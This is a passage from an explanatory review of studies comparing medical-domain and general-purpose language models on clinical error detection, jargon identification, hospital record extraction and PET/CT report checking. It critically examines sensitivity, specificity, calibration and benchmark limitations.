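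sensitivity + specificity − 100% = share both right − share both wrong

Llama 3.1-70B had a sensitivity of 63.6%, a specificity of 51.4% and a Both-Correct Rate of 20.0%. These averages imply that it got both notes wrong in only about 5% of pairs. When it gave the two notes in a pair different answers, it classified both correctly about four times out of five. Its main weakness was giving both notes the same answer, which it did in about three quarters of pairs.

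### Medical models and their counterparts

Zhang and Beheshti compared each medical model with a general-purpose model of about the same size. The last column shows whether the two started from the same pretrained model:

| Medical model | Both-Correct Rate | General-purpose model | Both-Correct Rate | Same starting point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 23.1% | Gemma 3-27B | 10.2% | Yes |
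| MedGemma 4B | 15.0% | Gemma 3-4B | 4.6% | Yes |
| UltraMedical 70B | 25.7% | Llama 3.1-70B | 20.0% | No (Llama 3) |
| UltraMedical 8B | 20.0% | Llama 3.1-8B | 14.6% | No (Llama 3) |
| MediPhi 4B | 10.7% | Phi-4-mini | 12.7% | No (Phi-3.5 mini) |

The two 27B Gemma models are the most closely matched pair. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report*, Google trained the text version of MedGemma 27B with the same methods it had used to turn the pretrained Gemma 3 into a chat model, but added medical text. The difference in their results should therefore come mostly from that text. MedGemma 4B was also trained on medical images, so its lead has more possible causes.

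The UltraMedical comparisons are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues developed UltraMedical from Llama 3 models that had not been instruction-tuned, and Tsinghua C3I Lab's description of the 8B version confirms this. The general-purpose models in the comparison are from the later Llama 3.1 series and were instruction-tuned by Meta. UltraMedical's lead may come from its medical instructions, its general ones, or something in Meta's training that makes Llama more likely to report errors.

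MediPhi's score, two points lower than Phi-4-mini's, is also hard to interpret. *A Modular Approach for Clinical SLMs Driven by Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that MediPhi is based on Phi-3.5 mini, which is a generation older than Phi-4-mini. MediPhi may have improved on its own base model and still scored lower than Phi-4-mini.

That leaves two properly matched pairs, and the medical model did better in both. Zhang and Beheshti attribute such gains to medical pretraining, but MedGemma 27B and the UltraMedical models had no medical pretraining beyond that of their base models.

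Another possible explanation is that the medical models learned the right answers to some of the test cases during training. Three of the four test sets come from MedQA. MedGemma's training data includes 9,275 MedQA questions, and UltraMedical's includes about 9,300, along with 51,800 synthetic questions derived from MedQA. The general-purpose models may also have been trained on MedQA questions, but their developers did not single out these questions for medical training.

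The results for each test set give a hint:

| Lead in Both-Correct Rate (percentage points) | MEDEC | MedErrBench, English | MedErrBench, Chinese | MedRECT, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B over Gemma 3-27B | 9.5 | 19.2 | 1.4 | 21.4 |
| UltraMedical 70B over Llama 3.1-70B | 4.1 | 16.6 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

Almost three quarters of UltraMedical's lead comes from one English set built from MedQA, as one would expect if familiarity with the questions helped. MedGemma's largest lead is on the Japanese notes. Remembered questions are unlikely to explain this lead, because Ma and colleagues describe MedQA as a collection of exam questions from the United States and China. MedGemma's lead on these notes is the study's strongest sign that medical training improved a model's judgement.

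Chance also affects the results. With about 100 pairs in a test set, a rate near 25% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. The spreads that Zhang and Beheshti report measure variation between runs, not this sampling error.

Ma and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about medical models on their own notes. MedGemma 27B was right on 54.3% of the English and 60.5% of the Chinese notes, while Llama 3.3 70B, a larger general-purpose model, was right on 58.2% and 67.5%. They did not test Gemma 3-27B, which shares a base with MedGemma, so the two studies don't contradict each other. MedGemma can be better than Gemma and still be worse than other models a hospital could choose.

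### Fewer false alarms, more missed errors

The Both-Correct Rate makes the medical models' advantage look larger than it is. Balanced accuracy, calculated here from the published sensitivity and specificity, rises much less:

| Average over all 16 runs | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-27B | 85.2% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| MedGemma 27B | 61.2% | 56.0% | 58.6% |
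| Llama 3.1-70B | 63.6% | 51.4% | 57.5% |
| UltraMedical 70B | 47.0% | 73.5% | 60.3% |

MedGemma's Both-Correct Rate is more than double Gemma's, but its balanced accuracy is only 5.5 points higher. Gemma's rate was bound to be low because its specificity was 21%, meaning it identified only that share of the correct notes as error-free. MedGemma's specificity of 56% allowed a higher rate, even though its sensitivity was 24 points lower.

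Suppose a hospital gave each model 100 notes with errors and 100 correct notes. Gemma would miss 15 errors and raise 79 false alarms, while MedGemma would miss 39 errors and raise 44 false alarms. Llama 3.1-70B would miss 36 errors and raise 49 false alarms, while UltraMedical 70B would miss 53 errors and raise 27 false alarms. UltraMedical's balanced accuracy is less than three points higher than Llama's.

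The smaller medical models also found fewer errors than their general-purpose counterparts. MedGemma 4B found 66.5% of the errors and Gemma 3-4B found 94.2%, while UltraMedical 8B found 43.4% and Llama 3.1-8B found 70.9%. However, medical training does not always make a model flag less, since UltraMedical tends to flag more when the task is to identify specialist vocabulary.

### How the prompt and the language shift the errors

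The averages above combine two prompts that produced very different results. Separate averages for each prompt, again over all four test sets, show how much depends on the wording:

| | Neutral prompt: sensitivity / specificity | Balanced accuracy | Conservative prompt: sensitivity / specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-27B | 96% / 7% | 51% | 74% / 35% | 55% |
| MedGemma 27B | 86% / 31% | 59% | 37% / 81% | 59% |
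| Llama 3.1-70B | 85% / 25% | 55% | 42% / 77% | 60% |
| UltraMedical 70B | 67% / 58% | 62% | 27% / 89% | 58% |

Adding a few words of caution to the prompt cut MedGemma's sensitivity from 86% to 37% without changing its balanced accuracy. The instruction worked much like a higher decision threshold, reducing false alarms but causing the model to miss more errors. MedGemma outperformed Gemma with both prompts. With the neutral prompt, it found more errors than Gemma did with the conservative prompt, at a similar specificity, so its advantage isn't just due to a higher threshold for flagging errors.

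UltraMedical led Llama by seven points with the neutral prompt but trailed it by almost two with the conservative one. Jeong and colleagues had also found that the better-performing model changed with the prompt.

When the prompt changed, seven of the 15 models switched from flagging most notes to clearing most of them on at least one test set. The most striking case among the medical models is MedGemma 27B on the Chinese notes, half of which contain an error. Without random sampling, it flagged 77% of them under the neutral prompt and 8.5% under the conservative one.

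How often a model flagged notes also varied between test sets. Zhang and Beheshti call a model biased towards "yes" if it flags at least 60% of the notes and towards "no" if it flags fewer than 40%. By this measure, eight models changed category between sets. Qwen 3-8B flagged 36% of the Chinese notes and 69% of the Japanese. UltraMedical 8B flagged about half of the English notes but 32% of the Chinese and 27% of the Japanese.

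Zhang and Beheshti attribute the shifts to language, but the test sets also differ in other ways. In the Japanese set, 64% of the notes contain an error, so even a perfect classifier would count as biased towards "yes". MedGemma 27B received that label for flagging 65%. Llama 3.1-70B flagged 50% of the notes in one English set and 78% in the other. A hospital therefore has to measure the balance of errors again whenever it changes the kind of note, even if the language stays the same.

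### Quoting the right sentence and misjudging it

The models had to quote the passage they marked as wrong, so Zhang and Beheshti could check where each model had reported an error. For pairs in which a model had flagged both notes, they counted a quotation as correct if it matched the altered sentence or covered at least 60% of its words.

On the MEDEC notes, 69% of the models' quotations from faulty notes matched the altered sentence, while a randomly chosen sentence would match about 13% of the time. The figure was 87% for the English MedErrBench notes, 70% for the Chinese ones and 42% for the Japanese ones. In 38% of the MEDEC pairs the models examined, they quoted the altered sentence from the faulty note and the corresponding sentence from the correct one, and called both wrong. In the baseball player's case, a model would object to aortic stenosis in one note and to hypertrophic cardiomyopathy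 in the other.

This suggests that the models are better at locating a possible error than at judging whether it is one. But locating it may be easy in these notes, because the altered sentence usually contains the diagnosis or treatment, the obvious place to look for a mistake. Zhang and Beheshti acknowledge that the models may be responding to prominent terms. A quotation saves a doctor who reviews the flags from searching the note, but even a relevant quotation is not evidence that the flag is right.

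Zhang and Beheshti suggest two remedies but tested neither. Developers could fine-tune models on pairs of faulty and correct notes, or split the task into two steps, first finding the critical sentence and then judging it.

### Stronger general-purpose models

All 15 models are small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers, which keeps patients' data in-house. For comparison, Zhang and Beheshti also tested GPT-5 mini, a commercial OpenAI model from August 2025, on the MEDEC notes. Its Both-Correct Rate was 42.3%, compared with 24.3% for UltraMedical 70B, but its F1 of 0.66 was lower than Gemma 3-4B's. The published figures imply that GPT-5 mini found roughly 60% of the errors and cleared nearly 80% of the correct notes.

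Larger models from the same period were not clearly better. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) reports that GPT-5, given no solved examples, was right on 67.6% of the notes in MEDEC's full test set, which includes the real hospital notes. Models with similar accuracy can differ widely in how many errors they miss and how many correct notes they wrongly flag. In Ben Abacha and colleagues' earlier tests on the same set, OpenAI's o1-preview had an accuracy of 67% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 70%. The results by error type imply that o1-preview found about 95% of the errors but recognised only 38% of the correct notes as correct, while Claude found 63% of the errors and recognised 78% of the correct notes.

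Doctors find the task difficult too. Two of them judged 569 of the MEDEC notes and were right on 79.6% and 71.6%. Some of the supposed errors are debatable. One note describes a tired, pale woman with heartburn and mild anaemia who has a stool test for hidden blood. The answer key marks this as an error because her doctor should have referred her for an endoscopy. One of the two reviewers considered the note correct, and the other objected instead to the lack of follow-up after an earlier cervical biopsy. No model can be expected to reach a Both-Correct Rate of 100% with labels like this.

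Current models do much better on at least one narrower checking task. In *MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of medical physics calculations, five of twelve models caught at least 96.7% of the planted errors with at most 4% false alarms. On matched pairs, the same rates would guarantee a Both-Correct Rate above 92%. But most of those errors were large, and a calculation has a definite answer that a model can work out. It is less clear how well current models would judge a questionable diagnosis or treatment.

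### Flagging errors for a person to review

Zhang and Beheshti conclude that the evidence does not support letting these models check notes on their own. They say a model that flags readily might be useful for selecting notes that may contain an error, provided a clinician reviews every flag. They add that errors must be common enough for a workable share of the flags to be right, and that the hospital must watch for alert fatigue, when clinicians start to ignore warnings because so many are false.

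The first condition is hard to meet. Suppose 50 of 1,000 notes contain an error, and the models perform as they did on average in the tests. Gemma 3-4B would flag 47 of the faulty notes and 882 of the correct ones. Clinicians would still have to read 929 notes, and about 4% of the 71 they skipped would contain an error, barely better than the 5% expected if they skipped notes at random. MedGemma 27B with the neutral prompt would flag about 700 notes, including 43 of the 50 with errors, so roughly one flag in 16 would be right.

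Real notes may contain errors far more often than this. In a survey that Ben Abacha and colleagues cite, one in five patients who had read a clinical note reported finding a mistake. Grattan's reviewer found errors in most of the residents' notes, but only by checking them against other records. A model given only the note cannot make that check.

All the errors in the paired tests are also substitutions, in which a wrong statement replaces a right one. Leaving out an allergy or a new symptom can be just as dangerous. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that models tend to overlook omissions when they compare AI-written notes with the conversation between doctor and patient. Having clinicians review the flagged notes would not make up for this, because they would never see the notes that the model had wrongly cleared.

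## A medically tuned model that labels too many terms as specialist

Zhang and Beheshti found that UltraMedical 8B tended to report no error in clinical notes, including many that contained one. An UltraMedical model of the same size tends to answer "yes" when asked whether a medical term is specialist language. In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, Keng and Sun (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical with Meta's general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on terms from health records, without solved examples in the prompt. The general model scored higher on both tasks. Keng and Sun then examined the internal workings of both models to find the cause.

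### Defining a term and judging its difficulty

The terms come from a dataset that Yao, Kantu and colleagues built in *README* (2023) for software that explains health records to patients by finding the difficult terms in a note and defining them in everyday language. Experts read 18,178 sentences from de-identified records and marked every term that someone with a seventh-grade education (about age 12) would find hard.

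In Keng and Sun's definition task, the model is given a term, the sentence it appears in and five definitions. Keng and Sun chose the four wrong definitions that were closest in meaning to the right one, leaving out near-duplicates. For "aorta", the wrong options describe other large blood vessels. The task has 1,495 questions, and guessing would get 20% right.

In the identification task, the model labels each term as specialist (medical language that a layperson would probably not understand) or ordinary. The 2,990 terms are split evenly between the two, so accuracy equals balanced accuracy and guessing would get 50%. Experts had marked every term in the dataset as hard, so Keng and Sun had to create the ordinary half by relabelling terms. They used a program to compare each term's medical definition with its non-medical definitions in Wiktionary, a free online dictionary, and relabelled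 the term as ordinary if the medical definition was sufficiently similar to a non-medical one.

In both tasks, the answer is the option letter with the highest score, so neither model can lose points for an invalid reply. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals:

| Accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | UltraMedical |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the definition | 76.1% (73.8–78.2%) | 74.1% (71.8–76.3%) |
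| Identifying specialist terms | 58.8% (57.0–60.6%) | 53.1% (51.3–54.9%) |

The two-point gap on definitions amounts to about 30 questions, and the intervals overlap, so chance could explain it. A paired comparison like the one Jeong and colleagues used would be more sensitive, because both models answered the same questions. The gap would be statistically significant if exactly one of the models was right on fewer than about 15% of the questions, but Keng and Sun do not report that figure. When they removed the instruction to act as a clinical assistant, the gap shrank to 0.3 points. The result doesn't suggest that medical training helped with definitions, and it is only weak evidence that the training hurt.

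On identification, the two models' intervals do not overlap, and in a paired test the probability of such a lopsided result by chance was below 0.1%. The general model also scored higher with all five versions of the prompt, by 4.2 to 9.3 points. But neither model was good at the task, and UltraMedical was barely better than guessing.

The same two models differ more widely on a broader test. *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 87 tasks based on health records, case reports and online consultations in nine languages. Without solved examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 29.0 out of 100 and UltraMedical scored 20.2. UltraMedical's score rose by more than half when the prompt contained five examples, so it probably scored low partly because it failed to infer what kind of answer the task required. On medical exams, however, Tsinghua C3I Lab had reported that UltraMedical led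 by five points.

### Almost every disagreement goes the same way

On 565 terms in the identification task, one model was right and the other wrong:

| | Only UltraMedical wrong | Only the general model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary term labelled specialist (false alarm) | 367 | 1 |
| Specialist term labelled ordinary (miss) | 1 | 196 |
| Total | 368 | 197 |

In 563 of these 565 cases, UltraMedical answered "specialist" and the general model answered "ordinary". The counts imply that UltraMedical's sensitivity was 13 percentage points higher than the general model's and its specificity was 24 points lower.

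UltraMedical labelled "vaccination" as specialist, and also "elevated" in a sentence about elevated demand on the heart. Keng and Sun suggest that it relies too much on the clinical context and too little on the word itself. The general model tended to miss clinical uses of everyday words, such as "dressings" on a surgical wound and "compression" as a treatment for poor circulation in the veins.

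A lower decision threshold would also find more specialist terms and produce more false alarms. Keng and Sun do not report AUROC, so it is unclear whether UltraMedical is worse at telling the two kinds of term apart or just labels terms as specialist too readily. The accuracies imply that both models were wrong on another 1,035 terms, more than a third of the test.

### Confidence in the wrong answers

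Keng and Sun measured how strongly each model favoured its answer by the gap between the scores of the two option letters. On the terms that only UltraMedical got wrong, its average margin was 3.04. The general model's average on the terms that only it got wrong was 1.64. A margin m corresponds to a confidence of

1 / (1 + exp(−m))

so these averages correspond to about 95% and 84%. For "vaccination", UltraMedical's margin was 5.75, or a confidence of 99.7% in an answer that counted as wrong. A hospital that sent only low-confidence answers to a person for checking would miss many errors of this kind.

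In the calibration plots, the general model's points lie closer to the diagonal of perfect calibration. UltraMedical's accuracy falls below its confidence in the high-confidence groups on both tasks, so it is overconfident in the answers a user would be most likely to trust. Keng and Sun's discussion gives no ECE values, so the size of the difference is hard to judge.

The definition task is better evidence of overconfidence than the identification task, where a model that is right 53% of the time will look overconfident unless it is unsure of nearly everything. The two models were almost equally accurate on definitions, but UltraMedical's confidence was still less reliable.

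Keng and Sun see this as a potential drawback of adapting a model to medicine, but the medical content may not be the cause. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* that training after pretraining generally makes models overconfident, whatever the subject. The instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B, a general-purpose model, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.24 on the MMLU exam questions.

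UltraMedical's preference learning probably contributes to the excess of specialist labels. It included direct preference optimisation, which, according to *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), pushes a model towards overconfidence because it trains on how answers rank, not on how often each is correct. Meta also used preference learning for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the difference between the two models may come from how each team applied it.

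Other comparisons show no consistent effect of medical training on calibration:

- Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs*, asked four models to state their confidence on 1,179 questions about medical images. The medical model LLaVA-Med had the worst ECE, at 0.44, and two general-purpose models had 0.33 and 0.28. But another medical model, MedVLM-R1, had the best, at 0.26.
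- Testoni and Calixto (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, tested ten open models on 1,810 clinical exam questions. The two biomedical models did not give consistently better or worse confidence estimates than the general-purpose ones.
- Li and colleagues found Meditron overconfident in the middle of the range, but better calibrated than several small general-purpose models.

### How the parts of the model add up to an answer

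To find the source of the false alarms, Keng and Sun used a method from *When Parts Are Greater Than Sums* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2024) that splits a model's answer into contributions from its parts. An 8B Llama model has 1,056 of these parts, because each of its 32 layers has 32 attention heads and one feed-forward block. An attention head brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block processes the information at each token.

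The method follows the way the model computes its answer:

1. The model represents the last token of the prompt as a long list of numbers.
2. In each layer, the attention heads and the feed-forward block read this list and add their own output to it.
3. After the last layer, the model rescales the total and converts it into a score for each option letter.

Since the final list is a sum, the score of a label y is also a sum:

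s(y) = sum over parts j of w_j × g_j(y)

Here g_j(y) is what part j adds to the score of y, and the weight w_j is 1 in the unmodified model. Suppose four parts add +1.5, +0.9, −0.4 and −0.8 to the margin in favour of "specialist". The total is +1.2, so the model labels the term "specialist". Setting the first weight to zero changes the total to −0.3 and the label to "ordinary".

The same sum makes it possible to score each part as a separate classifier. In eight general classification tasks, Chang and colleagues found that some parts did better than the whole model and others did worse than guessing. Between 23% and 30% of the parts gave the same label to every text.

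### What the two models share

The same four parts did best on the definition task in both models. Each alone chose the right definition 71% to 76% of the time, nearly as often as the whole model. The rank correlation between the two models' orderings of parts, weighted toward the best parts, was 0.72, where 1 would mean an identical order. Removing the 20 best parts lowered both models' accuracy to the level of guessing. Removing a single attention head in layer 17 lowered accuracy by 6.5 percentage points in the general model and 7.3 in UltraMedical.

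The identification task has no such core. The correlation was 0.59, and the two models shared none of their five best parts. Removing any one of the leading parts changed accuracy by less than half a point. UltraMedical's accuracy even rose when Keng and Sun removed the general model's best parts from it.

Keng and Sun conclude that medical training mostly changed how much existing parts of the model contribute and did not move the knowledge elsewhere. Research on other models fits this view. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a small model to compare numbers strengthened the output of existing attention heads without changing what they do. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on example answers concentrates new behaviour in a few heads, while reinforcement learning spreads it more widely.

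The method measures only what each part of the model adds directly to the final score. A part can also influence the answer by changing the input to later layers, so medical training may have reorganised the model in ways this analysis can't detect.

### Reweighting the parts

Keng and Sun next adjusted the 1,056 weights and left the rest of the model unchanged. They looked for the weights that minimise

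−(sum of log P(correct label)) + λ × (sum of |w_j|)

The first term rewards probability on the correct labels. The second pushes weights towards zero unless the part is useful, and λ sets how strongly.

Reweighting UltraMedical nearly switched off attention head 27 in layer 30 and the feed-forward block in layer 29, two parts near the end of the network that had pushed strongly towards "specialist". In the general model, the same two parts kept weights of 0.39 and 0.27. Reweighting also corrected UltraMedical's labelling of "addiction" in a medical history and "tablet" in a drug order as specialist.

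Reweighting raised UltraMedical's accuracy on identification from 53.1% to 56.1%, about halfway to the general model's 58.8%, although Keng and Sun write that it closes the gap. It lowered the general model's accuracy to 57.8%, which they attribute to that model having no strong bias to correct. On definitions, UltraMedical gained 0.1 points.

The paper attributes the gain to 270 corrected false alarms against 146 new misses. That is a net improvement of 124 terms, but the reported gain of three percentage points corresponds to only about 90. The reported p-value of 0.01 also implies that roughly 1,000 or more answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse, far more than the 416 in this explanation. Unless one of the figures is wrong, reweighting changed many answers in both directions and did much more than remove false alarms.

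A simpler correction, adjusting only the final label probabilities, might have worked about as well as reweighting. Chang and colleagues compared the two methods using the same labelled examples. With 24 examples, the simpler method raised Llama 3 8B's average accuracy from 76.3% to 79.0%, and reweighting raised it to 79.5%. Keng and Sun did not test the simpler method on UltraMedical, where most of the errors are in the same direction.

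Either method requires labelled examples, so the classification is no longer zero-shot. Keng and Sun used 1,200 labelled terms for identification and 4,183 questions for definitions, but fewer may be enough. In *Data-Efficient Adaptation of LLMs via Attention Head Reweighting*, Oikarinen, Chen and colleagues (2026) learned one weight per attention head from 10 to 100 examples. With ten examples, their method averaged 75.0% on six non-medical datasets, against 71.2% for the best standard fine-tuning method. The advantage disappeared with 100 examples. Reweighting also requires access to a model's internal values, which rules out most commercial services.

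### Doubts about the labels and the comparison

The identification labels are the weakest part of the study. Yao and colleagues' experts marked all 2,990 terms as hard for lay readers, including those that Keng and Sun later relabelled as ordinary using an automatic filter. When UltraMedical labelled "vaccination" as specialist, it agreed with the experts but not with the filter. A program that always answered "specialist" would match the experts on every term but score 50% in this test.

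The filter can also mislabel terms, because it treats a Wiktionary definition as everyday language unless the entry has one of 17 tags, such as "medicine" or "anatomy". If a medical definition has no such tag, the filter may classify a specialist term as ordinary. Keng and Sun acknowledge that automatic filtering is imperfect. In a parallel test with terms from materials science, where another language model helped choose the ordinary words, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 73.9%. Its lower score of 58.8% on medical terms may therefore be due as much to the labels as to the difficulty of medical language.

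UltraMedical's apparent bias towards "specialist" could also reflect a preference for the letter A, because "Yes" was normally option A. When Keng and Sun reversed the options in one version of the prompt, the model's accuracy barely changed, at 53.9%. But they reported only accuracy for that version, and a preference for A could have left accuracy about the same by turning false alarms into misses. The two parts of the model that reweighting switched off were also among the best at picking the right letter in the definition task, so they may have more to do with producing answer letters than with recognising medical terms.

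The study covers one pair of small models from 2024. Zhang and colleagues did not start from Meta's instruction-tuned model, so the bias toward the specialist label could come from any part of their training material, medical or general. Keng and Sun tried to train a medical model under controlled conditions, but it was not reliable enough to use.

Neither task determines a patient's care. In software that explains notes to patients, UltraMedical's errors may be less harmful than missing a specialist term. An unnecessary definition of "tablet" wastes a few seconds of the reader's time, but a patient who takes "compression" in its everyday sense may misunderstand the treatment.

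## Hospital tests against trained classifiers and current general models

A hospital that wants to classify its notes has four realistic options: run a medical-domain model on its own computers, run a general-purpose model there, send the notes to a commercial model, or train a small classifier on labelled notes. Comparing medical models with their base models helps with only part of this choice.

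Privacy rules and hardware often further limit which models a hospital can use. Lausanne University Hospital in Switzerland, for example, can't send patient data to outside services. Its researchers tested language models on a server with three graphics processors that had 72 GB of memory in total. The processors were too old for the compact number format of many current models, so the researchers had to convert the models to a larger format and move parts of them into slower, ordinary memory.

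### Six local models on French records

*“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* (2026) compares six open models of 8 to 24 billion parameters on the Lausanne hospital's French records, without solved examples. Two are medical-domain models from EPFL's Meditron series: Meditron3-8B, built from Llama 3.1 8B, and Meditron3-Phi4, built from Microsoft's 14B model Phi-4. The comparison also includes general-purpose versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4. Three of the seven tasks required finding information in a document:

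| F1 | Planted fact | Personal identifiers | Immune side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron3-8B | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | over 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Meditron3-Phi4 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Phi-4 | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Falcon3 10B | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | over 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

The search for side effects is the task closest to classification. The models had to identify which of twelve immunotherapy side effects, such as colitis (inflammation of the bowel) or pneumonitis (inflammation of the lungs), appeared in each of 400 discharge letters from the cancer department. No model did well, and both medical models scored lower than their general-purpose counterparts.

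Meditron3-Phi4 scored lower than Phi-4 overall because of two of the twelve side effects, pancreatitis (0.00 against 0.67) and diabetes (0.17 against 0.55). Both models averaged about 0.3 on the other ten. The 95% confidence intervals of their overall scores also overlap, so these letters are weak evidence that the medical training hurt performance and no evidence that it helped.

The planted-fact test shows a clearer loss. The researchers inserted "The dinosaur is called Jackson" and "Jackson is purple" at separate points in discharge letters of 1,000 to 3,000 words, then asked what colour the dinosaur was. Phi-4 found the answer 87% of the time and Meditron3-Phi4 61%. Llama 3.1 8B almost never missed it, while Meditron3-8B found it 88% of the time, and about a tenth of the answers it gave were wrong. Answering needs no medical knowledge, but it does require finding the relevant lines in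 a long note, which a classifier must also do.

Meditron3-8B failed completely at finding personal identifiers, such as names, dates and telephone numbers, which hospitals remove before sharing records. It gave the patient's name as "John Doe" in every record. The researchers suspect that safety training caused this, but they had no version of the model without that training for comparison. Four of the other five models also scored zero on names, although they found some other identifiers.

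The hospital already had a trained classifier for this task, a RoBERTa model. RoBERTa belongs to the BERT family of small language models, which label text instead of writing replies. After training on 3,010 labelled documents from the hospital, it scored 0.94. The published overall scores don't quite match the scores for the separate kinds of identifier, but a plain average of the separate scores still gives 0.90 for RoBERTa and 0.39 for the best prompted model. The training documents and test records come from the same earlier project, and any overlap would inflate RoBERTa's score, though probably not by enough to explain the gap.

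The medical models did no better on the writing tasks. Clinicians found invented information in 11 of 20 translations by Meditron3-Phi4 and in 2 of 20 by Phi-4. The researchers blame Meditron3-Phi4's poor translations on its fine-tuning, which limited its output to about 1,000 tokens. They also suggest that medical training weakened the Meditron models' reasoning, their French or their ability to follow instructions. Trouble following instructions is plausible for the smaller model, Meditron3-8B. The study lists it as an "Instruct" model, but it has had no instruction tuning, according to EPFLiGHT's description.

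Larger medical models have a similar record on a broader set of clinical texts. On the BRIDGE test, which also covers summarising and question answering, Wu and colleagues found that Me-LLaMA 70B scored 32.3 out of 100 without solved examples, while Llama 3.1 70B scored 39.1. Me-LLaMA is built on the older Llama 2, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of medical training, but a hospital choosing between the two would still do better with Llama 3.1. Meditron-70B scored only 15.7, or 32.1 with five solved examples in the prompt. MedGemma 27B scored 40.8 and Gemma 3 27B scored 39.9, a difference that chance could explain.

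### A small classifier trained on PET/CT reports

A PET/CT scan shows where a radioactive sugar collects in the body, which helps doctors find cancer and judge whether treatment is working. The written report has a detailed findings section and a short conclusion. In *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports*, Warr, Anthony and colleagues (2026) tested whether models detect contradictions between the two sections, such as a mass described in the left lung in the findings but in the right lung in the conclusion.

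The team collected 30,633 reports by 23 radiologists at Oxford University Hospitals. Radiologists don't routinely mark errors in old reports, so the team wrote a program to create them. It changed only the conclusion, in one of five ways:

- swapping left and right
- changing the location, such as "upper" to "lower" or "lung" to "liver"
- changing the severity, such as "mildly" to "markedly"
- replacing a conclusion that reports disease with one that reports none, or the reverse
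- using the conclusion of a different patient's report

The test set contained 3,000 original reports, which the team treated as correct, and 8,500 altered versions of them. Warr and colleagues trained BERT models of four sizes on about 24,500 other reports, with errors from the same program, and compared them with three general-purpose models that had no training on the task:

| | Parameters | Errors found | False alarms | Balanced accuracy |
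|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 12 layers | 94 million | 97.3% | 7.9% | 94.6% |
| BERT, 6 layers | 15 million | 94.7% | 5.8% | 94.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, zero-shot | 70 billion | 84.6% | 14.2% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3 32B, zero-shot | 32 billion | 86.9% | 18.6% | 82.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B, zero-shot | 27 billion | 82.8% | 18.1% | 81.8% |

Balanced accuracy has a slightly different meaning here because the team averaged sensitivity over the five kinds of error before combining it with specificity. Otherwise, the 3,000 swapped conclusions, which every model detected easily, would have counted the most. The prompted models had more trouble with single-word changes. Llama detected 70% of the severity errors, compared with 97% for the 12-layer BERT.

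The comparison slightly favours the prompted models in one respect, because Warr and colleagues tried ten zero-shot prompts and reported the one that scored best for each model on the test reports. Some of the prompts differed very little, but listing the answer "false" before "true" raised Gemma's false-alarm rate from 16% to 71% and Qwen's from 15% to 35%. Llama's changed by only three percentage points.

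BERT was also faster, processing the whole test set in a minute or less on a single graphics processor, while Llama took over two hours.

### Training on the task and training on medical text

BERT's pretraining on PET/CT reports, its training on the task, or both could explain its ten-point lead. Warr and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on the same reports and artificial errors, without first pretraining it on PET/CT text. Its balanced accuracy rose from 84.0% to 94.4%, level with the BERT models, so training on the task was enough to close the gap.

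Pretraining was still essential for BERT. Before training the models on errors, the team hid 15% of the tokens in the training reports and trained the models to fill them in. This step raised the 6-layer model's balanced accuracy from 56.5% to 93.7%. The 12-layer model flagged every report without it and reached 94.5% with it. Also training the models to tell real pairs of findings and conclusions from random ones added less than a percentage point.

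These results are consistent because the BERT models started with random parameters, whereas Llama had already learned from general text. The experiment shows that a small model needs some pretraining, but it doesn't compare pretraining on medical text with pretraining on general text. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) makes that comparison and reports that pretraining on clinical notes allowed small models to match or beat much larger ones trained on general text, after both had learned the task from labelled examples. The clinical models, with 345 million parameters, also did substantially better than large models given only a prompt, even when few labels were available.

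Medical pretraining can therefore help a hospital that trains its own small classifier, even though it has rarely improved zero-shot classification. The type of pretraining text may also matter, since both studies used clinical documents like those in the task, while most medical language models learned mainly from research articles.

### Artificial errors and real ones

BERT's advantage may be smaller in practice, because the same program produced the errors in its training data and in the test. Warr and colleagues checked this by removing certain word swaps from the training data. After training without swaps between "mild" and "severe", the 12-layer model found 72% of them in the test, down from 97%. Llama did about as well on severity errors in general, finding 70%. Removing the rarer swaps between "faint" and "intense" lowered the 12-layer model's detection rate by only nine percentage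 points.

The team also found seven reports in which clinicians had later corrected a real error. Four had left and right swapped, two contained typing errors and one was missing a "no" or similar word. BERT detected all four left-right errors, while Llama detected three of them and one typing error. Neither detected the missing negation. Seven reports are too few to rank the models, because finding four of seven is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere between about 18% and 90%. But BERT missed all three errors outside its training categories, as one would expect from a classifier trained on a fixed list.

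Errors were also unrealistically common in the test, appearing in 74% of the reports. If 50 of 1,000 reports in daily use contained errors, and detection and false-alarm rates were the same as in the test, the 6-layer BERT would flag 47 of them along with 55 correct reports. Llama would flag 42 along with 135 correct reports. Radiologists would have many fewer reports to check with BERT, but more than half of its flags would still be false.

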